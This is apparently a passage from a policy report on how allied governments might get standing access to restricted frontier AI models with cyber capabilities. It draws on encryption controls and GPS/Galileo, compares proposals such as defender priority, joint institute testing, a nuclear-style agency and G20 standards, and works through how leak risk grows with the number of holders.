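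Inspectors sometimes have good reasons to delay a warning. The Huawei centre normally told Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, the affected operators and Huawei about a flaw at the same time. In 2019 it withheld the full details of one flaw from Huawei so that Britain could protect its networks first. The White House gave a similar reason in September 2026 for testing new models before Britain did. The British delay applied only to a specific flaw, though, and the centre's oversight board described such cases as rare.

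### Encryption controls of the 1990s

In the 1990s the US government used export controls to try to stop strong encryption from spreading abroad. Encryption scrambles data so that only the intended reader can recover it. The controls failed, according to Solicitors Journal (2026). Programs such as PGP were soon available around the world, and the authorities investigated PGP's author for exporting munitions. The controls then mostly hurt American companies, whose foreign customers could get strong encryption elsewhere. A hosted AI model is easier to control because the developer never hands over a copy, and even someone who stole the weights would need a data centre to run the strongest models. But the comparison fits open-weight models well. Once one of them matches Mythos, withholding Mythos from a foreign government will achieve little, just as withholding American encryption achieved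 little when the buyer already had PGP.

### GPS and Galileo

The US military designed GPS with two levels of service. American forces and some allied forces received an accurate, encrypted signal. Until 2000, the military added errors of up to about 100 metres to the public signal to make it less useful for aiming weapons. This was a little like selling Fable 5 to the public while keeping Mythos 5 for chosen users, except that GPS users abroad had no contract and paid nothing.

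President Clinton ended the deliberate errors in the civilian GPS signal in May 2000, and the US government said it did not intend to bring them back. It kept the ability to deny the signal in a particular region during a conflict. Despite the American assurance and a much better free service, EU governments approved their own system, Galileo, less than two years later. They wanted the jobs and the business, but one of the main arguments for Galileo was that European aircraft, ships and emergency services should not depend on a signal that a foreign military could turn off.

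Many Europeans reacted to the June 2026 order in the same way, calling for home-grown AI. This is reasonable, because a promise not to use a power is less reassuring than not having the power, since a later president can break the promise. The United States seems to have understood this about GPS when it announced in 2007 that its next generation of satellites would not be able to degrade the public signal worldwide. This assurance was much more convincing than the one in 2000, but it came too late to prevent Galileo.

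An AI developer can't easily do the same, because it would have to hand over the weights, which is far riskier than providing a more accurate navigation signal. Ordinary contracts don't help much either. Solicitors Journal cites a study by the Cloud Legal Project at Queen Mary University of London, which found that AI companies often treat a government order as an event beyond their control. Their standard terms then excuse them from providing the service but usually still require the customer to pay. Large customers can sometimes negotiate better terms, such as adequate notice and a right to leave without penalty, but no contract can require a company to break its own country's law.

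Building an alternative was also easier for satellite navigation than it would be for AI. Galileo began its first services in December 2016, more than 14 years after governments approved it, but it was still worth having because navigation satellites stay useful for many years. A frontier model can fall behind within months, so a European developer would have to keep catching up. Europe could still use GPS after building Galileo. Most new phones use both systems, and the United States and Europe agreed in 2004 to make their signals compatible. A European agency could similarly use an American model for its hardest work and keep a weaker European one that nobody abroad can switch off.

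After Britain voted to leave the EU, the EU refused to guarantee it the same access as before to Galileo's encrypted signal for governments, even though British companies had helped build the system. Britain gave up on using Galileo for its armed forces, looked into building its own system, and dropped the idea in 2020. Similarly, if the EU built a frontier model, it would no longer need American permission to use one, but Britain might then need European permission as well.

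## Proposals for a standing access scheme

So far, governments have mostly had to negotiate access to each restricted model, and sometimes again for the next version. A standing scheme would replace these negotiations with rules that governments could read in advance. The rules would have to specify who qualifies, what form of access they get and when, how they must protect and use it, and who can revoke it. OpenAI's Daybreak already has such rules for vetted defenders, but OpenAI wrote them and can change them. The AI Act and the abandoned Diffusion rule put some such rules into law, but neither gives a foreign cyber agency access to a model.

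The main proposals are guarantees negotiated between governments, priority for defenders, joint testing by national institutes, an international agency modelled on nuclear inspection, and common standards agreed by the G20 group of large economies. Some of them have wider aims than access, so their answers have gaps:

| Proposal | Who qualifies | Form of access | When | Conditions | Who can revoke it |
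|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Negotiated guarantees | Allied cyber agencies, infrastructure operators and incident responders | Continued use of models, with a stored open-weight model as backup | At all times, even when others lose access | Left to negotiation | The home government, under published criteria |
| Priority for defenders | In the latest version, US agencies, contractors and infrastructure operators | Use of current and future cyber models | As each model appears | Protection for models and for the flaws users find | Left to each agreement |
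| Network of institutes | Testing bodies of ten members | Shared methods, and possibly shared tests | Ideally before release | Set by each developer | Each developer |
| International agency | States that accept inspection | Advanced chips and a share in AI's benefits | After years or decades of preparation | Safeguards and monitoring | Chip-exporting states, if a country fails inspection |
| G20 standards | Countries that sign | Independent assessment of developers | November 2027 at the earliest | Technical standards from AISI | Undecided |

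### Guarantees between governments

Woodward and Rogoyski compare access to frontier models with supplies of energy and weapons, which governments protect with standing agreements. They want the US government to publish its criteria for restricting a model, consult allies beforehand, make exceptions for them, and offer a remedy if it cuts them off. Under their scheme, developers would keep providing access to allied cyber agencies, infrastructure operators and incident responders even when other foreign users lost it.

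With a short list of named agencies, Anthropic could have done this in June. AISI could have continued testing while ENISA continued to settle its terms.

Consultation is harder to promise, because a government that thinks it has found a dangerous jailbreak won't want to spend a week on diplomacy before suspending access. An agreement could let it suspend access immediately for, say, ten days, after which access would resume unless the government had given the ally its reasons.

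An ally would also struggle to enforce the agreement, because a future president could ignore it. Woodward and Rogoyski suggest that allies use their strengths as leverage, such as the Dutch company ASML's lead in the machines that make advanced chips. Most allies have nothing comparable and would do better to negotiate as a group. The United States can also demand concessions. Woodward and Rogoyski point out that the United Arab Emirates accepted limits on its cooperation with China as part of its AI partnership with the United States. Another ally might have to give up some freedom in foreign policy for a guarantee it could not enforce.

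In addition to guarantees, Woodward and Rogoyski advise governments to encourage the use of at least two suppliers, preferably in different producer countries, and to keep an open-weight model on domestic machines. Since the producer countries are the United States and China, the second supplier could well be Chinese, which few allied cyber agencies would accept for work on flaws in their own systems. Keeping an open-weight model is more realistic. Woodward and Rogoyski estimate that the computing capacity to run such models for government and critical infrastructure would cost a country tens to low hundreds of millions of dollars. They also want security-critical users to regularly practise switching to the backup, so that an agency that lost the American model would still have a weaker tool.

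### Priority for defenders

Researchers at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank, write in Lawfare that they coined the term "differential access" in 2025. It means shaping who can use a model so that defenders gain more than attackers. A developer would judge applicants by how well they can protect the model and how many people depend on them, and would become stricter as models became more dangerous.

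In *Advancing America's Cyber Strategy with Differential Access*, Kraprayoon and Mittelsteadt turn the idea into a plan for the US government. A White House task force would identify the systems that most need protection, and officials would then negotiate agreements with developers covering current and future models. A clause like that would have helped ENISA, which received Mythos 5 but not Mythos 5.1. The agreements would also protect the results, including details of any unpatched flaws in government networks.

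The plan names only American recipients, but one of its main arguments applies to any government. Glasswing's partners examine commercial and open-source software, so Kraprayoon and Mittelsteadt conclude that only the federal government can secure the software it alone is responsible for. A Polish or Australian ministry has the same problem with its own software. To include allies, the US government could add to each agreement a list of approved foreign agencies and a rule on how much earlier American agencies may get access.

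Some countries could qualify for access but be unable to afford it. According to Kraprayoon and Mittelsteadt, Mythos costs roughly 25 times as much to run as smaller models, so they want the agreements to cover cheaper models too. A country with a small budget and many old systems might gain more from scanning them all with a cheaper model than from scanning a few with Mythos.

Some critics think the whole approach is misdirected. R Street Institute's *AI makes the cybersecurity game faster not new* argues that finding and patching flaws would do more good than sorting users into tiers. Stimson Center's *We Can’t Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power* argues that strengthening systems and spreading control widely would serve both security and democracy better than ever-tighter limits on access.

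These objections count more against relying on access alone than against giving defenders priority. Someone has to find the flaws before anyone can patch them, and a better model finds more. Supporters of differential access already accept that access is only a start. The Lawfare article criticises Anthropic and OpenAI for lacking a concrete strategy to turn access into defence where organisations need it most, and Kraprayoon and Mittelsteadt note that hospitals and utilities cannot keep shutting down systems to install patches. A scheme could ask each applicant to show who will fix the flaws the model finds, and how quickly.

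A stricter version of differential access would give only a few trusted operators access to the strongest models, and they would run test attacks for everyone else. A ministry could then learn its weak points without having an account that someone might steal. But the operator, which might be another country's government, would learn them too. That might be acceptable between close allies, but probably not between India and China.

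### Joint testing by national institutes

A scheme could build on an existing network of testing institutes. According to the Department for Science, Innovation & Technology's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*, the network began in November 2024 and links Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, Britain and the United States. Britain became its coordinator in December 2025, when the members changed its name from the International Network of AI Safety Institutes to the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. The new name reflects a focus on measuring models, and members mostly share knowledge of testing methods.

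The network could expand testing without asking developers to give all ten members access. A developer could give a new model to one or two lead institutes, and the other members could send them tests to run. Kenya's institute, for example, could write tests in Swahili for AISI to run. All ten members would receive the results, with the details of any unpatched flaw removed. This would answer the objection that each new tester mostly repeats what CAISI and AISI have done, because members would contribute new tests without needing their own access to the model.

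Britain may want AISI to play this role. IBTimes UK's *Andy Burnham Calls for Global AI Safeguards as Risks Near 'Tipping Point'* reports that the prime minister has offered AI companies AISI's expertise for independent testing of their models. The Emirati newspaper Al Bayan, citing a British government statement, describes an offer to other countries. An offer to countries would be much closer to a shared testing service, but AISI would still need the developers' permission to run other governments' tests.

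Joint testing depends on the lead institute getting the model in time. Membership in the network did not protect even its coordinator from the White House's request in September. A developer's written promise of a minimum testing period would be more credible if the US government endorsed it, since the American institute is also a member of the network. Joint testing would also not help agencies such as ENISA that want to use the model to search their own code.

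### An agency modelled on nuclear inspection

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) helps countries use nuclear technology for peaceful purposes and inspects them to check that they are not making weapons. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) proposes a similar agency for AI. It would promote access to AI and share its benefits, while setting safeguards and checking that countries followed them. Belfield expects the agency to grow in stages out of the institutes' network, starting with joint work on evaluations and ending with trial inspections of data centres.

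Countries would join because of a second agreement, which would cover chips. A state that did not regulate its frontier developers to the agency's standard would not be allowed to import the most advanced chips. Any state that accepted inspection could qualify, whether or not it was an American ally, so Kenya and India would face the same test as Canada. On paper, this makes the proposal the fairest of those considered.

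The nuclear comparison works better for chips than for models. Inspectors can count machines in a data centre, and Belfield notes that a few companies control many steps in the supply of advanced chips. But a finished model is a file, so inspectors could find every chip in a country and still miss a stolen copy. Belfield also admits that the proposal would be much less compelling if developers learned to train frontier models with far less computing power.

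Sharing the benefits is also difficult when the technology can be used for hacking. A country can have a nuclear power station without having a bomb, but Mythos 5 is useful to attackers as well as defenders. The closest equivalent to civilian nuclear power is a model with its safeguards on. The agency could promise that version to every member, but also promising Mythos 5 to every member that passed inspection would give rivals the means to break into each other's networks.

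Belfield separately proposes that the United States and its allies train frontier models together in a public-private partnership. The allies would then be part of the project and wouldn't need someone else's permission to use the models. But American companies already lead without them, so the US government would need a strong reason to share control, such as the allies' money or electricity.

Belfield thinks institutions like these could take years or decades to build, and political conditions have worsened since he wrote. Stan (2026), in *The US will ask the G20 not to build anything to govern AI*, reported on 1 September that the White House would press members not to establish new oversight bodies for AI. Later that month, all the G20 countries endorsed the Carolina Principles, which advise against creating such bodies, according to Business Standard's *US secures G20 support for light-touch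 rules on AI, emerging tech*. The guidelines are not binding, but a government that endorsed them would find it awkward to support a new agency a year later.

### Britain's plan for the G20

Britain takes over the G20 presidency from the United States in December 2026. NDTV's *UK To Put AI At Heart Of Its G20 Presidency In 2027* reports that Prime Minister Andy Burnham told the United Nations in September that he wanted global standards to ensure "the transparency and access we need". On 30 November he proposed a "Manchester Compact" for leaders to agree at their Manchester summit in November 2027. IBTimes UK lists four safeguards: humans would keep control of AI systems, developers would disclose risks and incidents, independent experts would assess how well companies manage those risks, and the public would benefit from the technology.

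Independent assessment is the only one of the four that could give a foreign government access to a model, but a developer could meet this requirement by hiring private evaluators, as OpenAI did in November, or by relying on CAISI. If Britain wants the compact to protect AISI's access, it will have to ask for a right of access specifically for government testers, with a minimum period before release.

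enikos.gr's *«Συμμαχία των Προθύμων» για το AI*, which relays a Politico article, reports that few people know what form the compact will take. Some British officials have two stages in mind. Countries would first agree on technical standards, which AI companies could largely police themselves. The countries would later try for a formal agreement on regulation, which the United States, China or both would probably resist. AISI was due to publish proposed standards before G20 leaders met in Miami in December.

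Britain could go ahead with fewer countries. The National's *King Charles leads push against 'misuse' of AI technology* (2026) describes the aim as a regulatory coalition of the willing. But without the United States, the coalition would have almost no restricted models to share.

According to enikos.gr, Burnham told the committee that November 2027 would be too late to agree safeguards. If open-weight models stay four to seven months behind, they will have caught up with today's restricted models before the leaders meet in Manchester. The compact could still help with later models, but governments that want access in the meantime will have to keep negotiating for it.

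### How the risk of a leak grows with each holder

Admitting more governments to an access scheme creates more places from which a model could leak. Suppose, for illustration, that each holder of the model has an independent 1% chance of a serious compromise each year. The chance that all *n* holders avoid one in a given year is 0.99^*n*, so the chance of at least one compromise is 1 − 0.99^*n*. Over five years, it is 1 − 0.99^(5*n*).

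| Holders | At least one compromise in one year | At least one compromise in five years |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 4.9% |
| 10 | 9.6% | 39.5% |
| 30 | 26.0% | 77.9% |

The real figures would differ, partly because the risks are not independent. If thirty agencies use the same login software, an attacker who finds a flaw in it might break into all of them. Shared weaknesses like this make leaks rarer but larger than the table shows. In the extreme case where all thirty agencies are always compromised together, the yearly chance of at least one compromise is only 1%, but every incident affects all thirty.

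Holders also differ in how well they protect themselves. Suppose 29 agencies each have a 0.5% yearly risk of compromise and one careless agency has a 10% risk. The chance of at least one compromise in a year is then about 22%. Excluding the careless agency lowers it to about 14%, the same reduction as excluding 21 of the careful ones. Attackers make this worse by looking for the weakest target. A strict security standard would therefore reduce the risk more than a low limit on the number of members.

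Models could also leak from the developer. Geoffrey Irving, AISI's former chief scientist, said in October that AI companies' security would not stop a hostile country from stealing their models (Butcher, 2026, *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban*). If a developer's own yearly risk of a leak were 5%, adding one foreign agency with a 1% risk would raise the total only to about 6%. Adding a well-protected agency could therefore affect the total risk less than fixing the developer's own defences. Kraprayoon and Mittelsteadt write that the security of an access programme also depends on contractors and every partner organisation.

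A thief would have access to a model for much longer by stealing its weights than by stealing an agency's API login details, which work only until someone notices the theft and cancels them. If thirty holders each had a 1% chance of theft per year, and each theft took a week to notice, a thief would have API access for about two days a year on average, which could still be enough to do serious damage. If all thirty held copies of the weights, a thief would have a copy for an average of about 50 days in the first year, and nobody could take it back.

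A stolen copy loses value as open-weight models catch up, so most of the harm from a theft would come in the first several months. The five-year figures therefore overstate the danger from any one model. But a scheme that gave members the weights of every new model would renew the risk with each release.

The benefits also grow with the number of agencies that have access. If thirty agencies each find 20 flaws in software that nobody else examines, they find 600 in total, and each can repair its own systems. The total will be much smaller if they all scan the same open-source program. With API access, the developer can limit the damage from a stolen account, which could justify admitting thirty agencies or more if each has its own software to repair and meets the security standard.

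Thirty agencies would find roughly the same flaws with copies of the weights as they would through an API. Having the weights would keep their code on their own machines and prevent any foreign government from cutting off their access. But a stored open-weight model provides both benefits without creating another copy of a restricted model that someone could steal.
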